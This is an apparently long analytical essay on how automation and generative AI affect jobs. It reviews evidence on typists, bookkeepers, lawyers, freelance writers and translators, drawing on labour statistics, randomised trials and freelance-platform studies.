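The typewriter made typing a large occupation, as the economist David Deming describes in Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*. Most people write by hand at about 30 words a minute, but a trained typist could reach 100 on an early typewriter and make several copies at once. Businesses began to record far more of what they did, and every typewriter needed an operator, so typists and secretaries grew from less than 0.5 per cent of American workers in 1900 to 3 per cent in 1950.

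Word processing at first left typing to specialists. In the early 1970s the term often meant an office arrangement in which a central group of operators did everyone's typing on automatic typewriters. Hunt and Hunt's figures show that the number of typists fell from 1.04 million in 1970 to 800,000 in 1980, while the number of secretaries rose from 2.9 million to 4.1 million. Personal computers then made it easy for people to type their own documents. According to FRED's *Employed full time*, the number of American women working full time as typists or word processors fell from 268,000 in 2000 to 40,000 in 2025.

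Other office jobs shrank too. Deming reports that office and administrative support fell from 12.7 per cent of American employment in 1980 to 6.8 per cent in 2022. NBER's *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022) uses a wider definition and finds that the share peaked at about 17 per cent in 1980 and had returned to its 1950s level by 2019.

The people who used to dictate letters took over much of the typing. According to Recording History's *The End of Dictation*, the personal computer, with a printer and word-processing software, reduced the need for skilled typists. The Los Angeles Times article gives "Do it yourself" as the motto of many 1990s offices, where workers made their own copies and did other tasks they had once left to assistants.

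Offices produced more information than ever, as the Jevons argument would predict, but typists got little of the extra work. The formula for total labour in the second section counts the hours people spend on a product, regardless of who works them. If clients use AI to draft their own contracts, lawyers could lose work in the same way, even if the total time people spend on contracts rises.

The typists' case also shows how easily forecasters can miss a turning point. In 1986, Hunt and Hunt reviewed several forecasts of falling clerical employment and found "no persuasive evidence" that a significant decline was coming. Like Jevons, they expected lower costs to increase demand, and they criticised two of the more pessimistic studies for leaving out this effect.

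Hunt and Hunt had reasonable evidence. Clerical employment had grown by about 4 million between 1972 and 1982. About 3 million of those jobs came from economic growth and 600,000 from the growth of industries that used many clerks. Employers had also increased the proportion of clerks among their staff, which added up to 450,000 more. In finance, however, clerks' share of staff had started to fall. Office work's share of total employment had peaked about six years before Hunt and Hunt wrote, but a recession made the decline hard to interpret. They correctly predicted that people would want more information, but this did not protect clerks as they had expected.

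### Bookkeepers and accountants

The spreadsheet program VisiCalc, whose first full year on sale was 1980, could recalculate in seconds what used to take an accountant a day. In a radio programme carried by Milwaukee Public Media (2015), VisiCalc's first registered owner, an accountant named Sneider, recalled that clients began to ask what would happen if they hired more people, charged less or borrowed more. Few clients would have paid for a day of arithmetic to answer each question, so the software created work for accountants that had hardly existed before.

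The radio programme *Planet Money* estimated the effect on jobs and found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* quotes an account that puts both changes in the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch. The net gain was 200,000 jobs, but the new jobs did not necessarily go to the clerks who lost theirs. Bookkeeping clerks typically have no degree, and few could have become accountants without several years of study.

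*The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans* (Maksymov, 2026) is almost certainly wrong that the number of American accountants quadrupled between 1980 and 2022, an increase it calls the "cleanest modern test" of the paradox. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the official count for 2024 as 1,579,800 accountants and auditors, so a quadrupling would mean that there were fewer than 400,000 in 1980. If *Planet Money* is right that the profession added 600,000 jobs, there were about a million.

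The number of accountants therefore grew by about 60 per cent. The periods don't match exactly, but that cannot explain the difference between 60 and 300 per cent. American employment as a whole also grew by roughly 60 per cent, so accountancy kept pace with the workforce after its core calculations became almost free. That is weak support for the claim that cheaper work made the profession boom.

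The more recent record is mixed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found the number of accountants had fallen by 340,000 in five years, to 1.6 million. Part of the reason is supply, since fewer people are taking the professional exam. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* reports that American accounting firms added 88,100 jobs between 2021 and 2025, of which only 3,930 were for accountants and auditors. Most of the rest were in areas such as sales, technology, project management and data science, and many of them were skilled jobs.

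### Why employment rises and then falls

The numbers of tellers and typists both grew for decades and then fell. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and jobs*, found the same pattern in American textiles, steel and cars, using data spanning two centuries. Employment in each industry at first rose along with productivity, then fell as productivity kept rising.

The change came from demand. Faster automation can't explain it, because productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in both periods. In the early nineteenth century, a typical adult had one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when it got cheaper. Power looms eventually removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew, so output must have risen more than fiftyfold. By the mid-twentieth century, most people had full wardrobes, so they bought only a little more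 when prices fell further.

Bessen explains this with a simple model. People have many possible uses for cloth, and they buy it only for uses worth more to them than the price. Each price cut adds less valuable uses, until few remain to be added. He finds that a lognormal distribution of these values, in which most are modest and a few are very high, fits all three industries closely.

In an invented example, buyers have 1,000 possible uses for a piece of cloth. Half of those uses are worth more than an hour's labour, and the price of cloth depends only on the labour in it. The table shows what happens as machines repeatedly halve that labour.

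| Hours of labour per piece | Pieces bought | Total hours of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 152 |
| 4 | 83 | 332 |
| 2 | 244 | 488 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 756 | 378 |
| 0.25 | 917 | 229 |
| 0.125 | 981 | 123 |

The first halving more than quadruples sales, so total labour doubles. The last raises sales by only 7 per cent, so labour falls by almost half, even though the machines improve at the same rate throughout. An industry in the second row and one in the fifth could therefore adopt the same software and see opposite effects on jobs.

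If professional services follow this curve, the effect of automation on jobs in each one depends on where it is on the curve. The unmet need for legal help that Chang describes would put some legal work near the top of the table, while a mandatory monthly report is near the bottom. Bessen expects industries with substantial unmet demand to gain jobs from automation, but says that how demand responds has to be measured for each industry. Past growth is a poor guide because it looks much the same whether an industry has most of its growth ahead of it or is about to peak.

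Pay can take a long time to rise, even when employment grows. According to Bessen's 2015 article, factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution and rose sharply only after technical skills and training had become standardised. Weavers' pay rose in the late nineteenth century, when the ability to coordinate work across several looms became valuable.

### New kinds of work

People who lose work in one occupation may find it in another that did not exist before. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, who used census records and people's own written descriptions of their jobs. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 per cent of American workers were in jobs introduced since 1970. New work paid similar people more than existing work did, and this pay advantage was four times larger when the job was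 linked to new technology. The advantage faded as more people learned the skills.

This is good evidence that economies keep creating work for people, but the figure counts workers in new kinds of jobs without subtracting those who lost old ones. The pace was also slow, since 18 per cent over roughly 45 years is about 4 per cent of the workforce per decade. If, say, a tenth of all jobs disappeared in ten years, new work at that rate would not make up for the loss.

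Workers under 30 and those with more education are the most likely to do new work. In 1950 much of it was in factories and offices, but in recent years the largest share has been in professional and managerial jobs. People without degrees now find new work mainly in health and personal services, where it tends to pay less.

Some new jobs don't last. Tabulating machines analysed data on punched cards. According to Hunt and Hunt's figures, the number of people operating them nearly tripled in the 1950s, to 27,000, but fell to about 3,300 by 1980.

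### How far the precedents apply to AI

Tellers are a popular example partly because their survival was surprising. A fair sample would also include occupations that shrank or disappeared, and the Brookings op-ed lists several. The United States had almost 270,000 travel agents in 1990, and more than four in five of those jobs have gone. It had 67,000 lift operators in 1930, and lift operator is no longer an official job category.

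Data on every occupation are better evidence than a few chosen cases. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared the text of American patents since the mid-nineteenth century with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. Occupations with higher average exposure to new technology across their tasks later grew more slowly or shrank. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with the exposure concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could shift their effort to the rest. For example, automatic telephone switching did nearly everything an operator did and eliminated most of the jobs, while software that handles expense reports just gives an economist more time for research.

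This finding supports the distinction Oks draws from two machines and rests on far more evidence. To get closer to cause and effect, Liu and colleagues used breakthroughs in one field of technology to predict later inventions in another. But they compare occupations with each other, so their results are better evidence of which jobs gained or lost than of total demand for labour. Patents also don't show which employers adopted an invention.

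The results are less reassuring for professionals than the history of bank tellers. For most of the twentieth century, new technology increased demand for occupations that required more education. Technology aimed at mental tasks was associated with job growth before the 1960s and with job losses afterwards. Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse the long-term trend, shifting demand towards jobs that pay less and require less education. They assume in their model that AI will mainly automate mental tasks that need little experience, so their prediction could be wrong about senior professionals in particular.

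The older machines also had fixed limits. A cash machine could not learn to sell a mortgage, and VisiCalc could not work out which "what if" questions were worth asking, so tellers and accountants could move to other tasks within their own jobs. AI can already attempt both tasks, and a new version may do them better a few months later. A profession could therefore go through its equivalent of the cash machine and mobile banking within a few years, leaving its members much less time to adjust than tellers had.

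## Law: whether cheaper documents mean fewer or more lawyers

A legal brief's value depends mostly on whether the judge finds it more convincing than the other side's, while a clear will is useful whatever anyone else writes. AI can cut the cost of drafting both, but the effects on clients' bills and lawyers' jobs may be quite different for briefs than for wills.

### How much time AI saves on legal tasks

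The first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis took place in the summer of 2023. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had sixty law students at the University of Minnesota do four tasks typical of junior lawyers, some with GPT-4 and some without. The graders did not know who had used it.

| Task | Change in time with GPT-4 | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
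|---|---|---|
| Complaint | −24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | −12% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 therefore made the students faster but barely better. Where it did improve quality, weaker students gained most.

Later tools improved quality as well. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave upper-level law students six tasks to do with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, or without AI. There were 127 students, according to Werner (2025) in *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. AI raised productivity by 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six tasks. (The working-paper figures were 38 to 115 per cent for Vincent AI and 34 to 140 per cent for o1-preview.) Students using o1-preview produced some invented facts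 or cases, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many as students working without AI.

At the published rates, a ten-hour job would take between 4.3 and 6.7 hours. Clients would have to buy 1.5 to 2.3 times as much of this work to keep lawyers as busy as before.

These trials tested students using tools from 2023 and 2024, which are now out of date. The evidence on practising lawyers is weaker. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says* reports that AI halved drafting time at the law firm Ashurst, but Ashurst designed and ran the test itself. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a study in which 90 per cent of legal-aid professionals said they were more productive after a month with AI tools, but these gains were self-reported. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test on four software lawyers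 that found large time savings but did not measure any change in accuracy.

Finishing a whole case is much harder than drafting one document. The legal software company Harvey publishes a benchmark that counts a piece of work as complete only if it meets every requirement. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the best system's score on it rose from about 7 per cent in May 2026 to 25 per cent in October. In a separate run, a model met 83 per cent of the individual requirements. A lawyer therefore still has to find and fix what the software missed, though at that pace the protection may not last long. (Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that publishes its own legal-AI benchmarks.)

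### Why cheap documents may not buy cheap outcomes

Curl and colleagues distinguish between legal inputs, outputs and outcomes, which people tend to confuse. Inputs are what goes into legal work, such as lawyers' hours and software. Outputs are the contracts, motions and briefs that lawyers produce. Outcomes are what clients want, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. AI makes outputs cheaper, but they argue that three bottlenecks will by default keep outcomes expensive.

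The first is regulation. American unauthorised-practice rules forbid anyone without a law licence from applying the law to someone's particular circumstances. More than 70 per cent of defendants in debt-collection suits lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. New York offers them a tick-box form, but one of the defences it lists is "laches", which is based on the other side's delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and won a court order protecting the volunteers, but an appeal court overturned it. A company that offered an AI tool for the same purpose would run a similar legal risk.

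States also restrict who may own a law firm, which keeps out investors who might build larger and cheaper services. Arizona dropped its restrictions, and the number of providers it had authorised grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah loosened its rules but later raised its requirements, and its number fell from 39 to 11. Regulators can evidently open or close this market within a few years, so the rules don't reliably protect jobs.

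The second bottleneck is competition between opposing sides. When both sides can research and write more, neither gains an advantage, as in the contest between two firms in an earlier section. Litigants also have a motive that the contest model leaves out, because a side can win a better settlement simply by making the case expensive for its opponent. Deals are partly adversarial too. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, but length alone doesn't show whether the additions were useful. One legal scholar attributes the growth to useful protection against new risks, while others point out that German contracts seem to work as well with fewer words.

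The third bottleneck is human involvement. Even if drafting cost nothing, a judge would still need time to decide a case, and a company to understand what it was signing. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving the entire US civil legal-aid budget to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 per cent. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement. This bottleneck would disappear for contracts if clients were content to sign ones that only software had read.

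The argument is about the cost of legal outcomes, and its implications for jobs are less clear. In an arms race, clients keep paying, but the money could go to software companies instead of lawyers. Human involvement creates work for lawyers who advise clients, but in court much of the extra work falls on judges, whom taxpayers pay.

### What happened when discovery went digital

The main historical evidence for the adversarial bottleneck is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. When files became digital, lawyers could search them instead of reading through boxes of paper, which could have made discovery much cheaper, but companies also began to keep far more files. One side could demand huge quantities of documents, and the other could hide the important ones among thousands that did not matter.

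Discovery still accounts for roughly a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs per company rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties had produced more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

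Curl and colleagues admit that the limited evidence on discovery makes causal claims about digitisation difficult. The Fortune 200 figures come from the companies that pay the bills, and they are totals per company, so a rise in the number or size of lawsuits could explain part of the 74 per cent increase. They also end in 2008, before much of the software that now sorts documents by relevance came into use. The case shows that saving time on each document does not necessarily cut the total bill, but it doesn't show how large the bill would have been without the technology.

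It is even weaker evidence that lawyers will stay busy. Clients kept paying for discovery, but firms gave much of the document review to contract lawyers, and Reshef and Slattery's figures show that the profession did not grow relative to the workforce.

### Wills and other work without an opponent

Curl and colleagues exempt work such as estate planning from the adversarial argument. People don't make their wills longer in response to other people's wills, so a saving in drafting time can reach the client. This gives lawyers less protection than they have in adversarial work. If AI cuts the work on a will from five hours to one, lawyers would have to draft five times as many wills to keep their hours level. Some adults have put off making a will because of the fee, but each needs only one, with an occasional update.

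AI could also lower prices without doing any legal work. A 2017 study by Clio, which sells software to law firms, covered 40,000 of its customers. It found that lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, at an average of $260 an hour, or $416 a day. Much of the rest of the day went on finding clients, administration and chasing bills. If software freed enough time for a lawyer to do, and collect payment for, 3.2 hours of legal work a day, she could halve her rate to $130 an hour and take in the same amount. The number of lawyers would then avoid falling only if clients bought at least twice as many hours.

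### More people are suing without a lawyer

The clearest change since 2022 is among people without a lawyer. Between 2005 and 2022, the share of American federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that it reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. They compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, because both should respond to the same changes in local court practice. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after they allowed for an earlier trend.

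The rise also occurred where one would expect AI to matter. The self-represented share of plaintiffs rose from 26 to 38 per cent in civil rights cases, where a plaintiff has to write a long complaint, and from 2.9 to 3.4 per cent in intellectual property cases. Small-claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, did not rise.

This is good circumstantial evidence but not proof. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a related paper, Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), for failing to prove that AI is driving the increase. Shah and Levy largely concede this, calling their findings descriptive and saying only that the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

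The text of the complaints also leaves some doubt about how much of the increase AI caused. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 suits a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35 per cent of the later suits were additional. But he found signs of AI drafting in only 13.9 per cent of free-form complaints from two categories with especially large increases, after subtracting the rate of false alarms before ChatGPT. Either AI caused less than half of the increase, or many people used it in ways he could not detect. The second is quite possible because detection is unreliable. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Californian complaints, depending on its settings.

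For lawyers, the more important question is whether these people would otherwise have hired one. The answer appears to change with the starting date.

| Comparison | Self-represented cases | Cases with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 to 2025 | +86% | +21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | +62% | −3% |
| Cohen-Sasson, quarterly average before and after ChatGPT | +55% | −3% |

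None of these comparisons suggests that people are abandoning lawyers in large numbers. Cohen-Sasson found that civil rights filings rose both with and without lawyers, and that in the other category he studied closely, the decline in cases with lawyers began before ChatGPT. In 2025, inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services was 12 per cent above its 2010s trend, though most of that gap had opened by 2021. Many of the new litigants probably would not have sued otherwise.

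Among finished cases with free-form complaints, courts dismissed 61 per cent of those with signs of AI drafting and 54 per cent of the rest. The AI-style complaints contained more legal citations but have so far won no more often. The surge does not consist mainly of the poorest litigants either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 per cent. A failed suit may still matter to someone who could never have brought one before.

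### Work for the other side and for the courts

Lawsuits that people file without a lawyer, using AI, can create paid work for defence lawyers, because a suit that costs the plaintiff almost nothing can still be expensive to defend. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, attorneys at the firm Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess such claims early to control their costs.

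The federal surge in self-represented cases is too small to matter much for the profession. Zhang and colleagues count about 19,000 more of these cases in 2025 than in 2022. If each took a defence lawyer 50 hours, which is a guess, they would provide full-time work for about 530 lawyers billing 1,800 hours a year. Law firms in the 42 states that Zhang and colleagues track employed about 420,000 lawyers on average between 2010 and 2024, not counting partners. State courts could matter far more, since they handle over 90 per cent of civil litigation. Stanford HAI found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in California.

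Much of the extra work falls on the courts. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses and orders in the first 180 days of self-represented cases, and found that by mid-2025 the total per court was 158 per cent higher than before AI. The courts can't hire more judges to keep up, because only Congress can create federal judgeships. In Canada, a British Columbia appeal judge quoted in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) warns litigants that the court's time is limited. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 self-represented cases to judges in its 2025–26 year, up from 477, though *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the increase to AI.

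### What law firms charge

Hourly billing gives law firms a reason to keep prices up. If AI cuts a ten-hour job to four hours, a firm that charges $600 an hour bills $2,400 instead of $6,000. To avoid this, it can raise its rate to $1,500, do more work on the case or switch to a fixed fee. A client who can't judge the quality of legal work, even afterwards, will find it hard to tell whether the extra work was worth paying for.

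So far, hourly rates have gone up. The 100 highest-earning American firms increased their revenue by 13 per cent in 2025. Among the 50 of them in a Thomson Reuters sample, hourly rates rose by about 9 per cent and hours by only 0.1 per cent. But hours at midsize firms, which charge much less, grew by roughly 5 per cent in the second half of the year.

Zhang and colleagues suggest how AI could contribute to higher rates. Suppose a top firm bills 600 hours of difficult work at $1,200 and 400 hours of routine work at $700, an average of $1,000. If AI helps cheaper rivals win half of the routine work, the firm's average rises to $1,075 even though no client pays a higher rate. The firm may also charge its remaining clients more, because they are the least likely to leave over price.

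But companies were moving work to cheaper firms long before generative AI, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the 2025 figures. The trends in patent and tax work support their caution. AI scores well on both, and large firms' hours in both had fallen, but much of the decline came before 2022.

Clients have not moved many lawyers onto their own payrolls since 2019 either. The share of privately employed lawyers working outside law firms rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019, but only to 29.0 per cent by 2024. In-house teams may be doing more work with the same number of lawyers, which a headcount would not show.

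### Whom law firms hire

If AI reduced the need for lawyers, hiring of new graduates should fall early. The best American hiring figures come from NALP's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026), the annual survey by an association of legal career professionals.

| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 |
| Graduates with jobs | 35,335 | 32,619 |
| Employment rate | 93.4% | 92.8% |
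| Jobs in law firms | 20,810 | 19,869 |
| Jobs in firms of more than 500 lawyers | about 7,130 | 6,588 |

The employment rate was the second highest NALP has recorded, and a record 84.6 per cent of graduates took jobs that require admission to the bar. But the number of jobs fell by 7.7 per cent, and the largest firms hired fewer graduates for the first time in over a decade.

Much of the fall in jobs reflects the smaller class, which had 2,700 fewer graduates. Law firms hired 55 of every 100 graduates, up from 53 the year before, and the largest firms took about 18 in both years. Most of the class started law school before the release of ChatGPT, so AI does not explain its size. The Trump administration also contributed to the fall in jobs by freezing federal hiring in January 2025 and cutting funding to many non-profit organisations. The number of graduates taking federal jobs fell by 37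 per cent, and the number taking public-interest jobs fell by 14 per cent.

The largest firms are the better place to look for an effect of AI, because they could have kept hiring the same number from a smaller class and chose not to. They have also cut the summer programmes through which they recruit most of their new lawyers, so NALP expects a further fall for the Class of 2026. NALP leaves open whether firms are correcting for the hiring boom after the pandemic or beginning a lasting change driven partly by AI. The pay figures are also inconclusive. The median starting salary in law firms fell by 3.1 per cent to $155,000, while the median for all graduates rose by 5.3 per cent to $100,000.

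These figures cover only people with law degrees, so they would not show a change at a firm that hired as many graduates as before but stopped replacing paralegals who left. Paralegals do much of the routine drafting and document work that AI handles best.

The beginners whom firms do hire may learn less if AI does the simple work, though a trial at the University of Minnesota is somewhat reassuring. It involved about 100 law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, one of the researchers explains that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it. But the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and a short trial can't show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer's judgement.

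## Writers and translators: whether buyers still pay for a person

Writing and translation are among the occupations where AI can replace people most directly. This is because a copywriter sells only the text, whereas a lawyer is also licensed and can be sued for mistakes. Anyone is allowed to write a product description, so a client who likes ChatGPT's version can use it without a professional's approval.

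### An early experiment on professional writing

The best-known experiment on professional writing took place in January and February 2023 and used GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, through the survey website Prolific. Each did two short tasks, such as writing a press release or a delicate email, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. People from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

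Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent and raised grades by 18 per cent. Weaker writers improved most. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so being a good writer mattered much less with ChatGPT.

Most participants added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and those who edited it spent about three minutes doing so. People who used ChatGPT got no better grades than its unedited output. An employer could conclude either that each writer can now do more or that the writer is unnecessary.

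The experiment could not show how employers would respond, because Noy and Zhang fixed the number of tasks and paid for all of them. No client could order more press releases in response to a lower price, or stop hiring writers. If real work sped up as much as the tasks did, clients would have to buy two-thirds more writing to keep writers' hours the same. Noy and Zhang thought demand for programming might expand massively if it became cheaper, but were less sure about advertising. Their tasks also suited ChatGPT because they needed no inside knowledge of a company and no precise facts.

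### Freelance websites after ChatGPT

Freelance websites are a good place to look for an early change in demand, because clients hire for short jobs and can stop at any time. Most studies of these sites use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in demand for work that ChatGPT can do with the change in demand for other work over the same period. The difference between the two changes estimates ChatGPT's effect, provided that demand for both kinds of work would otherwise have followed the same trend.

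Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who is AI replacing?* that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Their earlier version (2024) used 1.4 million posts from one large site and put the fall for writing alone at 30 per cent. The manual group included data entry as well as audio and video work. If ChatGPT also reduced demand for data entry, the true effect on writing was larger.

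Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million job posts into 116 groups by the skills they required. They classed 12 groups as substitutable, meaning a non-expert could do the work with a language model, and 59 as complementary, meaning AI made the work faster but it still took an expert. They used the remaining 45, which AI hardly affected, for comparison.

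Job posts for substitutable skills fell by 24 per cent relative to the unaffected groups, largely because posts in the unaffected groups rose by 17 per cent. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 17 from 24 and report that substitutable posts fell by 7 per cent in absolute terms, but the two changes should be multiplied (1.17 × 0.76), which gives a fall of about 11 per cent. The decline was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less.

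The results varied widely between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Writing about property for sale or rent | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Fiction writing | No significant fall |
| Editing | No significant fall |
| Building AI chatbots | +179% |

These estimates are less reliable than the overall one, because some kinds of work may already have been growing or shrinking before ChatGPT. The largest falls are still plausible, since the first version of ChatGPT could write something like an "about us" page, which needs a few facts and a pleasant tone.

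Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked individual freelancers rather than job posts. Their data cover about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less, relative to freelancers in less affected fields.

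The 2 per cent figure probably understates the loss. Most freelancers get no new job in most months, and the way Hui and colleagues adjust for these zeros makes their result hard to read as a percentage. The chance of getting at least one new job in a given month fell by about a tenth. The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, and people who had lost most of their work were probably the most likely to leave.

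### Whether skill protected writers

Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong record protected freelancers from losing work, whether measured by past jobs, earnings, ratings or hourly rates. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers go further and write that the most skilled freelancers lost more than others. In their paper, however, they call this evidence only suggestive, and many of the differences are not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that a strong record did not help than that it made things worse.

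Noy and Zhang's experiment offers a possible explanation. If ChatGPT brings a weak writer close to the standard of a good one, clients have less reason to pay extra for the good one. Hui and colleagues report that the best freelancers charged more and did not lower their prices much after AI arrived.

Teutloff and colleagues compared job posts by the level of experience clients asked for. Relative to unaffected work at the same level, posts for substitutable skills ended up 26 per cent lower for veterans, 24 per cent lower for people with intermediate experience and 17 per cent lower for novices, though the differences are too uncertain to rank the three. In complementary work, posts for more experienced people roughly kept pace with unaffected work. Posts for novices also grew, but ended up about 15 per cent lower than if they had kept pace. This fits the argument about bottleneck tasks,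 because experience was valuable where a job still needed an expert but gave writers little protection where software could do the whole job.

Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining job posts for writing and coding were more complex, better paid and more competitive. As with the accounting clerks, average pay may have risen partly because the lowest-paid jobs disappeared.

Some freelancers moved elsewhere. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the supply of labour for text and programming jobs fell along with demand. In a study of 312,143 freelancers reported by Knowledge at Wharton, newcomers joined the site after ChatGPT's release and established workers changed how they competed. But learning a new field takes time, and a writer who becomes a programmer gives up any reputation she had as a writer.

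Writers in poorer countries may have less room to adjust. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi, who reported growing competition, and interviewed 20 of them. Freelancers do many hours of unpaid work, and the paper's model assumes that the time AI saves them on this work offsets part of their lost income. This benefit could be short-lived for tasks such as applying for jobs, because if everyone applies faster, each job attracts more applicants, as happened on Freelancer.com.

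### The decline continued

The studies above end in 2023, but clients have kept moving away from freelance writers. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all posts between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share of posts fell by nearly a third, from 1.84 to 1.27 per cent.

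People still want plenty of text. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled. The share is only a rough guide to demand, because the sample includes personal use and one article can take several conversations. But it suggests that many people who need a blog post now produce it themselves with AI, much as managers came to do their own typing.

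Substitution does not explain every change. The expected pattern was that work people often do with ChatGPT would lose share on Upwork and other work would gain it. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted this pattern. About half would have fitted by chance if ChatGPT use had nothing to do with the changes. Six kinds gained share even though people used ChatGPT heavily for them.

AI has also created freelance work, but little of it seems to be for writers. Job posts that involve AI have budgets about 52 per cent higher than similar posts that do not. Between 2023 and 2025, clients who posted such jobs shifted towards video, marketing automation and connecting AI to other software, while AI-generated written content lost share. In Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, Upwork says freelancers' earnings from AI work rose by 25 per cent in a year. Upwork earns money when clients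 hire freelancers, and Chin and colleagues all work for Upwork or OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in a hopeful account, which makes their figures on the decline in writing more convincing.

Company spending data point the same way, although they cover freelance work of every kind. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The share of Ramp customers' spending that went to freelance websites fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

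These figures exaggerate the decline. Stevens included only companies that were already using freelance websites in early 2022, so the data left out any new buyers who arrived later. Some of the companies would have stopped anyway when a project ended. Stevens also estimates that for each dollar companies cut from freelance spending, they spent 3 to 30 cents more on AI. The estimate leaves out the cost of staff who run the AI, but if it is roughly right, a freelancer could not keep the work by offering a modest discount.

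### Translators and machine drafts

Translators faced capable software years before other writers did. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their main comparison because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. Hui and colleagues cite research by Yilmaz and others which found that Google's software reduced translators' employment. Brookings cites a study which found that machine translation significantly increased trade between countries on eBay. Cheaper translation created more business, consistent with the Jevons argument, but software did the extra translating.

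Some translation platforms now pay people to correct machine drafts, which the industry calls post-editing. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes concerns that this work is badly paid and that translators have no say in the change.

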